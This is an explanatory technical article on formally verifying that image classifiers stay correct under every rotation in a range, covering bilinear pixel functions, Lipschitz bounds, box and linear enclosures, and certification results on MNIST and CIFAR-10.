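# Certifying vision systems against continuous image transformations such as rotation

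## What it means to certify an image pipeline over a range of angles

Certifying a vision system against rotation means proving mathematically that its output stays acceptable for every angle in a stated range. The standard small example is a neural network that correctly reads an upright handwritten 3. The proof must show that the network still reads a 3 at every rotation between −30° and 30°. The pictures come from MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale digits that researchers in this field use for their first experiments. The intended uses are in settings such as cars and landing aircraft, where the camera is rarely level and a misreading does more harm.

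### What testing finds and what it leaves open

The natural way to test a network is to rotate a digit and check whether the network still classifies it correctly. Fawzi and Frossard reported in 2015 that small rotations and shifts can fool image classifiers, and Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large scale in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. On MNIST, their ordinary network classified 99.31% of the unaltered digits correctly, and 95.68% after a random rotation of up to 30° in either direction. When they tried 31 angles per digit, one every 2°, and counted a digit as correct only if the network was right at all 31, accuracy fell to 70.98%. Adding shifts of up to three pixels lowered it to 26.02%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the combined search lowered accuracy from 92.62% to 2.80%.

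So a grid of angles is good at finding failures but cannot show that there are none. The 70.98% is only an upper limit on the share of digits classified correctly at every angle in the range, because testing a thirty-second angle could lower it but never raise it. A finer grid has the same limitation. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) considers a hypothetical sweep from 0° to 90° in a million steps, with correct answers at 30° and 30.00009°. The model could still fail at an angle between those two.

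Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled classifiers of ordinary photographs and found scattered patches instead of one solid block. Classifiers may mostly behave well between neighbouring angles, but correct answers at two neighbours are weak evidence about the gap between them. A search that followed the gradient of the network's error found fewer failures than the plain grid. It got stuck in poor local optima and left MNIST accuracy at 79.84%, while the grid brought it down to 26.02%.

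There are finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so checking every one is a proof. But angles are real numbers, and a proof for a range of rotations must cover infinitely many of them without checking each one.

### The pipeline and the property

A proof requires an exact description of how the image changes. Let $x$ be the original image and $\theta$ the angle. For rotation, the angle is the *transformation parameter*, the number that specifies the transformation. A shift needs two such numbers, and combined transformations need more.

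The software builds the rotated image one pixel at a time, and it works backwards. For the pixel at position $(i, j)$, measured from the centre, it computes the point of the original image that lands there:

$$(i\cos\theta + j\sin\theta,\;\; -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta)$$

This step is the *inverse mapping*. Going backwards ensures that every pixel of the new image has a source, but the source point usually falls between pixels. In an example from *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), for a rotation of −45°, the pixel (5, 1) maps back to the point (2.83, 4.24) on a grid whose pixel centres have odd whole-number coordinates. *Interpolation* assigns a value to such a point. The usual choice, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which here is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some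 source points fall outside the original image, and the software gives these a *padding* value, most often black.

A change of contrast and brightness may follow, which turns a pixel value $v$ into $\alpha v + \beta$. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) also clips the result to between 0 and 1. This stage does nothing for a pure rotation. The finished image, $g_x(\theta)$, then goes into the neural network $f$, which computes one score per class (ten for digits). The decision is the class with the highest score.

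With $c$ for the correct class, the property to prove is the one that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, use for classifiers:

$$f_c(g_x(\theta)) > f_i(g_x(\theta)) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in [-30^\circ, 30^\circ] \text{ and all } i \neq c$$

Equivalently, the correct class scores higher than every other class at every angle in the range. The image $x$ is fixed, so a certificate covers only that image, and a proof for one image of a 3 doesn't apply to another. When a network outputs a number instead of a label, there is no clear boundary between correct and incorrect outputs, so Yang and colleagues compute an interval that contains every output the network can produce over the range.

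### Running a network on a whole interval

A *network verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property of a network's output for every input in a given set. This can be fairly easy for a small network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with one that is about as small as possible. It takes a single input $x$ and computes $\max(0, 2x+1)$. The operation that replaces negative values with 0 is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of modern networks.

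A test runs this network on a single number, such as 0, which gives 1. A verifier can run it on an interval. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $2x+1$ lies between −1 and 3, and after the ReLU the result lies between 0 and 3. These few calculations cover infinitely many inputs. This method, called *bound propagation*, computes bounds on each operation's output from bounds on its inputs, one operation after another, and it works the same way through a network with thousands of neurons. The bounds are *sound*, meaning that they include every possible value, so whatever a sound verifier certifies is true of the mathematical model.

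Bound propagation can also fail to prove things that are true. Suppose the same neuron's output is the score of the correct class, and a rival class has the score $2x$. The correct class always wins by at least 1, because the gap is exactly 1 where $2x+1 \ge 0$ and larger elsewhere. A verifier that uses intervals computes a separate range for each score, 0 to 3 for the correct class and −2 to 2 for the rival. It compares the correct class's lowest score, 0, with the rival's highest, 2, and returns "not certified". These two extremes occur at different inputs, −1 and 1, but the verifier can't rule out that they occur together because the intervals don't record that both scores depend on the same $x$.

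In this case, we can easily fix the problem by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into five pieces of width 0.4 and analyzing each separately. On the last piece, from 0.6 to 1, the correct class scores at least 2.2 and the rival at most 2, so the correct class wins. It also wins on the other four pieces, so the five proofs together cover the whole range. Researchers call each piece a *split*.

A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds on the input set it receives. The interval method above is sound but incomplete. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, points out that complete verification is NP-complete, and the complete methods it compares have worst-case running times that grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers for larger networks therefore usually use looser bounds. When an incomplete verifier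 fails to certify an image, the network may violate the property somewhere in the set, or the bounds may be too loose to show that the property holds.

### Why a ball of noise will not do

A verifier takes a set of images as input. Much of the work on network verification defines this set with a noise model, in which every pixel may change by up to some amount $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The resulting set is called an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the original image, though it is shaped more like a cube. The model is useful because one short formula describes it and it suits any network, whatever its task.

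A 28-by-28 image of a digit has 784 pixels, and the noise model lets each one vary independently. Rotation varies only the angle, which changes all the pixels together. The rotated versions of a digit therefore form a curve in the space of possible images, whereas the noise ball is a solid region. Even *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which treats noise balls as the foundation for other kinds of robustness, acknowledges that no such ball can represent the set of rotations of an image.

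A ball can still be useful if it contains the whole curve, because a network that is right on everything in the ball is right on the rotated digits inside it. But the ball has to be large. Rotating an image by 30° moves a point ten pixels from the centre by about five pixels. For a stroke two or three pixels wide that runs outwards from the centre, this is enough to turn white pixels black and black ones white, so $\varepsilon$ has to be close to 1.

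The ball becomes useless long before that. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The balls around a 3 and an 8 therefore overlap, and since a network can give the grey picture only one label, no network can be certified on both digits. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the ball contains every image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same fact to check experiments, since an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, if only by replacing the input with a real example of another class.

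For very small angles the pixel changes are small and a ball can still give a certificate, but a poor one. Mohapatra and colleagues compared the ball approach with a method that tracks the parameter itself, using the same verifiers for both, and report certified ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger for the second. That figure summarises results for a whole family of image changes, including colour shifts, rather than rotation alone. The certificates discussed so far are *deterministic*, meaning that they hold with certainty for the mathematical model of the pipeline. *Probabilistic* certificates rest on random sampling and can be wrong with a small stated probability. *TSS* (2020), which develops probabilistic certificates for image transformations, reports that the standard noise-based version cannot handle these transformations, also because the pixel differences are too large.

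Training against noise also doesn't help much with rotation. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) attacked an MNIST network trained to withstand pixel noise. It kept 95.88% accuracy under a noise attack but only 0.57% under a search over rotations and shifts. A network trained to withstand rotations and shifts kept 96.63% under that search and 0.18% under noise. These attack results don't show what could be certified for either network, but they suggest that robustness to noise is a poor proxy for robustness to rotation.

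Verification requires a set that follows the rotation more closely. Cohen and colleagues explain that computing the exact set of rotated images is intractable, so certification methods compute an *enclosure*, a simple set (such as a box or a region between linear bounds) that contains every image the transformation can produce. The enclosure then goes to an ordinary network verifier, often one built for noise. If the network is correct on every image in the enclosure, it is correct at every angle in the range.

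An enclosure nearly always also contains images that no rotation produces. These add a second source of slack, which a complete verifier does not remove because completeness applies only to the set the verifier is given. A complete verifier may find a real mistake on an image in the enclosure that is not a rotation of the digit, even though the digit may be classified correctly at every angle.

### Counting certified images

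Each certificate covers one image, so researchers describe a network by the share of test images they can certify. They use two conventions for this share, and the difference between them matters.

Cohen and colleagues tried to certify a network released by Balunović and colleagues on the first 100 MNIST test digits, for rotations from −30° to 30°. The network classified 98 of the digits correctly before any rotation. The other two could not be certified, because the range includes 0°, where the network was already wrong. With the range divided into 6° splits, the method certified 86 digits. *Certified accuracy* is the share of all tested images that are both correct and certified, here 86 out of 100, or 86.0%. The *certification rate* counts only the images that were classified correctly before rotation, so it is 86 out of 98, or 87.8%. Balunović and colleagues also reported 87.8%, after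 discarding the misclassified images.

The choice hardly matters for MNIST, but it does for a less accurate network. The table shows this result alongside one for CIFAR-10, also from Cohen and colleagues, with rotations of up to 10°. The certification rates are identical to the first decimal place.

| | Images tested | Correct before rotation | Certified | Certified accuracy | Certification rate |
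|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° either way | 100 | 98 | 86 | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° either way | 100 | 74 | 65 | 65.0% | 87.8% |

On CIFAR-10, more than a third of the photographs have no certificate, and the network misclassifies most of those even without rotation. Judged by the last column alone, the two networks would look equally dependable. The certification rate is a fair way to compare two verifiers on one network, but certified accuracy seems better for judging the network itself.

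The method failed to certify twelve MNIST digits that the network read correctly. An attack gives an upper limit on the share of robust images and a certificate gives a lower limit, so the true share lies between the two. Balunović and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on each of their digits and fooled the network on none, so the upper limit was 100%. The lower limit depended heavily on the enclosure. They certified 7.1% of the digits with a separate interval for each pixel and 87.8% with linear bounds, using the same network and verifier. Cohen and colleagues then repeated the calculation with splits of 1° instead of 6° and certified all 98 digits, which showed that the remaining twelve were also robust.

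## How a pixel's value changes with the rotation angle

To enclose all the rotated images, a verifier needs to know how much each pixel can brighten or darken over the range of angles. The *pixel function* contains this information. It gives the value of one pixel of the rotated image as a function of the angle, and for the pixel at position $(i, j)$ it is

$$p(\theta) = I\big(R_\theta^{-1}(i, j)\big)$$

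Here $R_\theta^{-1}$ is the inverse mapping and $I$ is the interpolation rule.

### The source point moves on a circle

A rotation by $\theta$ about the centre takes a point $(x, y)$ to $(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$. Rotating by $-\theta$ undoes this. The cosines stay the same and the sines change sign, which gives the earlier formula for the source point of pixel $(i, j)$, with its coordinates now called $u$ and $v$:

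$$(u, v) = (i\cos\theta + j\sin\theta,\;\; -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta)$$

In the first coordinate, $i\cos\theta$ comes from the pixel's horizontal position, and $j\sin\theta$ comes from its vertical position, part of which the rotation makes horizontal. The second coordinate works the same way. Rotation preserves distances, so the source point moves along a circle of radius $\sqrt{i^2+j^2}$ as the angle changes. Software usually counts pixels from a corner of the image, so Cohen and colleagues' version subtracts the centre's coordinates before rotating and adds them back afterwards.

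For pixel (5, 1) in the example from Balunović and colleagues, with its angle of −45°, the cosine is $\sqrt2/2$ and the sine is $-\sqrt2/2$, so

$$u = \frac{5\sqrt2}{2} - \frac{\sqrt2}{2} = 2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83, \qquad v = \frac{5\sqrt2}{2} + \frac{\sqrt2}{2} = 3\sqrt2 \approx 4.24$$

Both (5, 1) and this source point are $\sqrt{26}$ from the centre, as they should be.

### Four pixels and their weights

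On a grid where neighbouring pixel centres are one unit apart, bilinear interpolation gives the source point the value

$$I(u,v) = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} x_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-l|)$$

where $x_{k,l}$ is the value of the original pixel at $(k, l)$. The first maximum equals 1 when the source point is level with the pixel horizontally, and it shrinks to 0 at a distance of one unit. The second does the same vertically. Their product is the pixel's weight, so only pixels less than one unit away in both directions count, and there are at most four of them. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The result therefore can't be brighter than the brightest of the four pixels or darker than the darkest.

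In the example, the pixel centres are two units apart, so each factor becomes 1 minus half the distance. The source point (2.83, 4.24) lies between the columns at 1 and 3 and between the rows at 3 and 5.

| Original pixel | Horizontal factor | Vertical factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.086 | 0.379 | 0.032 |
| (3, 3) | 0.914 | 0.379 | 0.346 |
| (1, 5) | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| (3, 5) | 0.914 | 0.621 | 0.568 |

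These weights produce the value of about 0.30 given earlier. The pixel at (3, 5) has more than half of the total weight, so its brightness can't exceed about 0.53.

### Smooth pieces joined at bends

The square cell between four neighbouring pixel centres is an *interpolation region*. Inside one region, the same four pixels contribute and the formula simplifies. Let $s$ and $t$ be the source point's horizontal and vertical distances from the lower left corner, and let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the pixel values at the lower left, lower right, upper left and upper right. Then

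$$I = a + (b-a)\,s + (c-a)\,t + (a-b-c+d)\,st$$

The last term multiplies the two coordinates together, which makes the formula quadratic. Both coordinates are themselves combinations of $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. Substituting them and multiplying out gives, inside one region,

$$p(\theta) = c_0 + c_1\cos\theta + c_2\sin\theta + c_3\cos 2\theta + c_4\sin 2\theta$$

where the constants depend on the four pixel values and on $i$ and $j$. The double angles come from the product $st$. A function of this kind is smooth, and it is never a straight line over any interval unless it is constant.

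Balunović and colleagues point out that the pixel function of a rotation is not piecewise linear. For a purely horizontal shift, the pixel function consists of straight segments, because the source point moves along a row at a steady rate while $v$ stays fixed. Rotation is harder to enclose partly because straight bounds cannot match its pixel functions exactly, however short the interval.

The function is continuous at the border between two regions because only the two pixels at the border's ends have any weight there, and both regions share them, so the formulas on either side agree. The slope can change abruptly at the border because, just past it, a new pair of pixels starts to contribute and the old pair stops. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, note that the pixel function is in general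 nonsmooth for this reason.

Pixel (5, 1) shows the effect. Over a 45° turn, its source point passes through three regions, crossing the row at 3 after 24.7° and the column at 3 after 42.7°. Balunović and colleagues list the pixel's value at five angles, given in radians:

| Angle (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

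These angles are positive, although the worked example rotates by −45°. The values seem to approach 0.30 at 45° (0.785 radians), so this is probably the same path with the opposite sign convention. The value falls by 0.05 between 0.2 and 0.4 radians, then by 0.13 between 0.4 and 0.5 radians, an interval half as long that includes the first crossing at 0.43.

The curve in this example is simple, with five angles and two bends, because the pixel is close to the centre. A pixel farther out can have a more complicated curve. On a 28-by-28 image, the source point of a pixel 10.5 units to the right of the centre and 0.5 above it meets region borders at eleven angles between −30° and 30°. This pixel's curve can bend at each of those angles, and it may rise and fall several times if the source point passes over several strokes of the digit.

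Interpolation also blurs the image slightly, so two rotations of 10° don't give the same image as one of 20°, which complicates some probabilistic certificates.

### A limit on the slope

A curve with many bends could do anything between two tested angles unless something limits how fast it changes. A number $L$ is a *Lipschitz constant* for the pixel function if

$$|p(\theta_1) - p(\theta_2)| \le L\,|\theta_1 - \theta_2|$$

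for every pair of angles in the range. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, describe such a function as "limited in how fast it can change". With a known $L$, the value at one angle limits the values at all nearby angles, and this is the basis of the bounds in a later section.

For rotation with bilinear interpolation, $L$ follows from the chain rule. Differentiating the source point's coordinates gives

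$$\frac{du}{d\theta} = -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{d\theta} = -i\cos\theta - j\sin\theta = -u$$

A source point far from the centre therefore moves faster, as on any turning wheel. Writing $I_u$ and $I_v$ for the slopes of the interpolated image in the horizontal and vertical directions, the slope of the pixel function is

$$p'(\theta) = v\,I_u - u\,I_v$$

Inside one region, $I_u = (1-t)(b-a) + t(d-c)$. This is a weighted average of two differences between horizontal neighbours. If neighbouring pixels differ by at most $D$, the average can't exceed $D$ in size, and the same argument applies to $I_v$. Hence

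$$|p'(\theta)| \le D\,(|u| + |v|) \quad \text{per radian}$$

with distances measured in pixels. The slope has no single value at a bend, but the limit holds on both sides of it. Since the function is continuous, adding up the changes over successive pieces extends the limit to the whole range.

In a 28-by-28 image, the corner pixel's centre is 13.5 units from the centre of the image in each direction. With $D = 1$, meaning that a black pixel may sit beside a white one, the limit there is 27 per radian, or 0.47 per degree. The sum $|u|+|v|$ is never larger than this for any pixel at any angle, so 27 is a valid constant for the whole image. (For pixels near the edge, $D$ must also cover the difference between the image and its padding.)

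A slope of 0.47 per degree would take a pixel from black to white in slightly more than 2°. For the four pixels around the centre, the slope is at most 1 per radian, or 0.017 per degree. Larger images have higher limits, because the same angle moves the source point across more pixels. At the corner of a 224-by-224 photograph, the limit is 223 per radian, enough to go from black to white in about a quarter of a degree.

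The constant cannot be made smaller without using information about the image. If a single white pixel has black neighbours, its value drops as the source point leaves its centre. To a first approximation, the drop is the horizontal distance moved plus the vertical distance moved, which is exactly $|u|+|v|$ per radian. Pixel values in real images usually change more slowly. Pixel (5, 1) in the example is about 2.55 pixel widths from the centre, which gives a limit of 3.6 per radian. The steepest average slope between two of its five listed angles is 1.75 per radian, about half the limit.

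The pixel values along the path give a smaller constant. Durand and colleagues take the largest gradient among the interpolation regions involved, and *TSS* derives a constant for each short interval of angles from the pixels that the source point passes over. This can help a lot on a handwritten digit because much of the image is black margin, and where all the pixels along a path are black, $D$ is 0 and so is the slope.

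Some methods require only that a Lipschitz constant exists. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the derivative of a bilinear transformation is bounded in each parameter, so placing the transformation in front of a network with a Lipschitz constant gives a combined system that also has one. The paper's search for the worst transformation is guaranteed to converge because this constant exists, but it never uses the constant's value. A proof about a stated range of angles requires more, because eventual convergence doesn't by itself show how much error remains when the search stops.

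### Nearest-neighbour interpolation and enumeration

The simplest interpolation rule copies the value of the nearest pixel. The pixel function then stays constant until the source point crosses the halfway line between two rows or columns, where it jumps to the value of the next pixel. If one pixel is black and the next is white, the value changes by 1 over an arbitrarily small angle. The function therefore has no Lipschitz constant, so a proof that relies on one cannot work with this rule.

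On the other hand, nothing changes between jumps. An image has finitely many pixels, so it has finitely many rotated versions, and checking them all is a proof, as it is for whole-pixel shifts. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, used this idea in a tool called VeriVis. For every pixel position $(i, j)$, VeriVis finds the points $(i', j')$ where the pixel's circle crosses a halfway line. The rotation that takes the pixel there is the angle between the two positions,

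$$\arccos\frac{ii' + jj'}{i^2 + j^2}$$

(The paper has $ij + i'j'$ in the numerator, which looks like a misprint.) VeriVis collects these critical angles from all the pixels into one sorted list, rotates the image by each of them and runs the network on the results. This requires no knowledge of the network's internals, and it identifies the angle that caused each failure it finds.

VeriVis copies pixel values without blending them, so it enumerates the angles at which a pixel's rounded position changes. For rotations of up to 2° in either direction, Pei and colleagues report the following maximum numbers of these critical angles for square images. The last column is a rough estimate for comparison.

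| Side of the image (pixels) | Critical angles reported | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,370 | 8,700 |
| 224 | 95,496 | 98,000 |
| 299 | 225,552 | 233,000 |

The estimate uses $|u|+|v|$ again, because it is also the number of halfway lines a point crosses per radian. Its average over an image of side $w$ is $w/2$. Multiplying this by the $w^2$ pixels and the 4° range (0.07 radians) gives about $0.035w^3$ crossings. Dividing by four accounts for pixels a quarter turn apart, which cross their lines at the same angles. The paper's introduction gives 95,496 as the number for a side of 299, but its table gives that number for a side of 224, and the estimate supports the table.

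Checking one image on VGG-19, an image classifier with 224-by-224 inputs, took an average of 714.5 seconds on a laptop with a graphics card. Over ten test images, with rotations of at most 2°, the network's label differed from the label of the unrotated image at an average of 25,308 critical angles per image. Pei and colleagues also tested commercial image-recognition services, but left out rotation because of delays and cost. At the $0.001 per query they paid, one 224-by-224 image would have cost about $95.

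Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, study the same jumps as a geometry problem and call the angles where they occur hinge angles. They prove that an image of radius $m$ has fewer than $8m^3$ hinge angles in a full turn. Pei and colleagues give a looser bound that grows with the square of the number of pixels, or the fourth power of the side length. However, their own counts of critical angles grow approximately as the cube of the side length. When the side increases from 224 to 299 pixels, the count grows by a factor of 2.36, while cubic growth would give 2.38 and fourth-power growth 3.17.

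Rounding error could make an enumeration of hinge angles incomplete. A program that computes angles as decimal approximations may put two nearly equal angles in the wrong order or treat them as one. Nouvel and Rémila avoid this by describing each hinge angle with three whole numbers and comparing angles using only integer arithmetic.

At a hinge angle, a source point lies halfway between two pixels. Under Nouvel and Rémila's rounding rule, one pixel has already switched to its next source pixel at that angle, while its counterpart on the opposite side of the centre has not. The image there differs from the images just before and just after it, so Nouvel and Rémila count twice as many distinct rotations as hinge angles. Strictly speaking, checking only the hinge angles can miss the images in between. Adding one angle inside each interval would cover those images too, but would require about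 twice as many checks.

An enumeration that covers all these cases is complete for software that rounds to the nearest pixel. It proves nothing about software that blends pixels, because the blended images are different and change continuously with the angle. Balunović and colleagues reject brute-force enumeration for bilinear interpolation because the set of rotated images is uncountable. Software that blends pixels but stores the result in 256 grey levels does produce finitely many images. However, each pixel would change whenever its value crossed from one grey level to the next, so the list of angles would probably be far longer than the lists in the table.

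### Bicubic interpolation

Bicubic interpolation uses the nearest sixteen pixels instead of four and weights them so that the slopes match at the borders between regions. The pixel function then has no bends, though its curvature can still jump. Image quality is a good reason to use smoother rules like this. Unser, Thévenaz and Yaroslavsky (1995), in *Convolution-Based Interpolation for Fast, High-Quality Rotation of Images*, report that the higher-order versions of their rotation algorithm outperformed the standard high-accuracy methods they knew of in speed and quality. Their algorithm rotates an image in three passes of one-dimensional shifts, so its pixel function would need its own derivation.

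To match the slopes, bicubic interpolation needs some negative weights. In a common version, the weights halfway between two pixels in a row are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If the four pixels are black, white, white and black, the result is 18/16, or 1.125, which is brighter than white. At the centre of a two-by-two white square on a black background, it is about 1.27. A verifier that assumes all pixel values lie between 0 and 1 would be unsound for such a pipeline, because it would leave out images the software produces. Clipping the values to this range fixes this without increasing the Lipschitz constant, but it puts bends back into the curve wherever the clipping starts or stops.

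The smoother curve has a larger Lipschitz constant here than the bilinear one. With the same weights, its slope along a row can reach $1.5D$, while the bilinear slope is at most $D$. Combining the rows can multiply the $1.5D$ by up to 1.25, because the absolute values of the weights can add up to more than 1. The product, $1.875\,D(|u|+|v|)$, is a safe upper limit, and at the corner of a 28-by-28 image it is 51 per radian, or 0.88 per degree. A proof based on this constant needs tested angles about twice as close together as a proof for bilinear interpolation. The real slope may stay well below the limit, since the worst cases in the two directions need not occur together.

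Balunović and colleagues, Batten and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all work out the case of bilinear interpolation. Balunović and colleagues write that their method also applies to other interpolation rules.

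## Boxes and linear bounds around the set of rotated images

Each angle gives every pixel one value, so the pixel functions together trace the curve of rotated images. Most verifiers can't take a curve as input, because they only accept sets described by linear inequalities. The simplest such set around the curve is a box, which has a lower limit $l_k$ and an upper limit $u_k$ for each pixel $k$, with

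$$l_k \le p_k(\theta) \le u_k \quad \text{for all } \theta \in [\theta_1, \theta_2]$$

The tightest box uses the minimum and maximum of each pixel function. It resembles a noise ball, except that each pixel has its own width, so a margin pixel that stays black at every angle has zero width.

The other common enclosure bounds each pixel function between two straight lines:

$$a_k\theta + b_k \;\le\; p_k(\theta) \;\le\; c_k\theta + d_k \quad \text{for all } \theta \in [\theta_1, \theta_2]$$

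An image belongs to this enclosure if there is a single angle at which all its pixels lie between their lines. A box is the special case where every line is flat. If the transformation has several parameters, each has its own coefficient and the lines become planes.

### An example with two pixels

Take a picture that is black up to and including its central column and white from the next column onwards. Between those two columns, bilinear interpolation gives a value equal to $u$, the horizontal coordinate of the source point in pixel widths. Let pixel A be at (0, 5) and pixel B at (1, −5). For rotations from 0° to 10°, the inverse mapping gives

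$$A(\theta) = 5\sin\theta, \qquad B(\theta) = \cos\theta - 5\sin\theta$$

| Angle | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 5° | 0.436 | 0.560 |
| 10° | 0.868 | 0.117 |

A brightens while B darkens, and their sum is $\cos\theta$, which stays between 0.985 and 1. The tightest box allows any A from 0 to 0.868 and any B from 0.117 to 1. It therefore contains an image with A = 0.868 and B = 1, which no angle produces.

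With $\theta$ in degrees, these linear bounds hold over the same range:

$$0.0868\,\theta \le A \le 0.0868\,\theta + 0.002, \qquad 1 - 0.0884\,\theta \le B \le 1.003 - 0.0884\,\theta$$

If A is 0.868, the angle must be at least 9.97°, so B can be at most 0.122, which rules out the bright combination.

Suppose a network makes a mistake when A + B exceeds 1.2. On the box, the sum can reach 1.868, so a verifier that uses only the box can't certify the network. Adding the two upper lines gives $A + B \le 1.005 - 0.0016\,\theta$, which never exceeds 1.005, so the linear bounds prove that the network is right at every angle. The proof works because the two $\theta$ terms nearly cancel. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, a verifier that does this kind of substitution throughout a network. It stores one lower and one upper linear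 expression for each neuron in terms of earlier quantities, then substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain.

Linear bounds become looser when the pixel functions bend. If the range is 0° to 20°, A turns fully white at 11.5° and stays white, and B turns fully black at 11.3°. The lines now have to accommodate a slope followed by a flat stretch. One valid choice is

$$0.05\,\theta \le A \le 0.01 + 0.086\,\theta, \qquad 1 - 0.089\,\theta \le B \le 1 - 0.05\,\theta$$

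At 10°, the linear bounds allow A = 0.87 together with B = 0.5. These values sum to 1.37, so the proof fails, although the real sum never exceeds 1. The linear bounds still exclude the image in which both pixels are white, while the box for this range excludes nothing.

Both kinds of enclosure are also convex, so they contain the average of any two images inside them. The average of a 3 rotated by −30° and the same 3 rotated by 30° superimposes the two and can look like an 8. If a network labels it an 8, no convex enclosure of the whole range of rotations can lead to a certificate, even if the network classifies every rotated 3 correctly.

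### Bounding one operation at a time

To compute an enclosure, a program needs limits that hold over the whole range of angles. An early approach was to treat the rotation code like a neural network and use bound propagation on it. Singh and colleagues did this with intervals. From an interval of angles, their analysis computes intervals for the sine and cosine, then for the coordinates of the source point, and finally for the pixel's value. (Their rotation code weights neighbouring pixels by straight-line distance, so it isn't quite bilinear.)

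Each step can make the bounds looser. For the pixel at (5, 5) and angles from 0° to 30°, the horizontal coordinate of the source point is $5\cos\theta + 5\sin\theta$. The cosine lies between 0.866 and 1 and the sine between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 4.33 to 7.5. The true range is narrower, 5 to 6.83, because the cosine is lowest at 30° and the sine is lowest at 0°, so no single angle minimizes both.

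Interpolation can widen the bounds much more. Suppose the source point may lie anywhere inside a cell with four white corners. The pixel's value is then exactly 1, because the four weights add up to 1. But each weight can be anything from 0 to 1, so adding four separate intervals gives a range of 0 to 4. Singh and colleagues reduce this error by computing a second interval, from the darkest to the brightest pixel that may contribute, and keeping only the overlap of the two.

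They tested the analysis on one MNIST digit, a 3, with each pixel changed by up to 0.001 and the image then rotated by any angle from −45° to 65°. The network had 610 neurons. They varied the number of boxes covering the range of angles and the number of smaller intervals analysed to compute each box.

| Boxes given to the verifier | Intervals analysed per box | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
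| 1 | 10,000 | No |
| 220 | 1 | No |
| 220 | 300 | Yes |

These four attempts show that slack can come from both the shape of the enclosure and the arithmetic used to compute it. With 10,000 intervals of about 0.01° each, the single box was probably close to the tightest possible, yet the proof still failed. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the "many spurious inputs" in the box. Better arithmetic couldn't have removed these inputs, because they come from the box's shape. With 220 boxes, each covering half a degree, the shape fitted well enough, but the proof succeeded only after the finer analysis also reduced the arithmetic slack.

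Mohapatra and colleagues write the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, in a toolkit called Semantify-NN. The combined network has only the transformation parameters as inputs, and the image becomes part of its fixed numbers. This works especially well for a change of brightness and contrast. If $z$ is the new pixel value before clipping, the clipped value is

$$\min(\max(z, 0), 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$$

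A change of hue reduces exactly to a few ReLUs, which an ordinary verifier already has rules for. Rotation doesn't reduce this way because its pixel functions are curved, so the rotation layer needs its own linear bounds.

Mohapatra and colleagues describe their framework, Semantify-NN, as more general and efficient than that of Balunović and colleagues, which bounds each pixel function as a whole. Batten and colleagues argue that splitting the transformation into layers, as Semantify-NN does, gives looser enclosures with standard verifiers. Their experiments compare their method with that of Balunović and colleagues but not with Semantify-NN, so they don't settle the disagreement.

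Linear bounds can also pass through the rotation code one operation at a time. Addition loses nothing, because two lines add up to another line. Multiplication is harder, and bilinear interpolation multiplies the two coordinates $s$ and $t$ of the source point within its cell. When both lie between 0 and 1, a simple pair of valid linear bounds is

$$s + t - 1 \;\le\; st \;\le\; s$$

At the centre of the cell, where $s = t = \tfrac12$, the product is ¼, but these bounds allow anything from 0 to ½. Interpolation then multiplies the product by $a - b - c + d$, which equals 2 if two diagonally opposite corners are white and the other two are black. In that case the pixel's bounds run from black to white, though its true value is ½. Any slack in the bounds on $s$ and $t$ loosens the pixel's bounds further.

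### Measuring the difference

Balunović and colleagues avoid the intermediate steps. Their tool, DeepG, fits lines to sampled values of the pixel function and then shifts them until they bound it at every angle. To compare DeepG with intervals, they picked 100 random test images from each dataset and discarded the misclassified ones. Both methods used the same splits and passed their enclosures to DeepPoly, and the interval method was configured to take roughly as long as DeepG. The table also includes Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table's last two columns show certification rates.

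| Transformation | Fooled by 100 random tries | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
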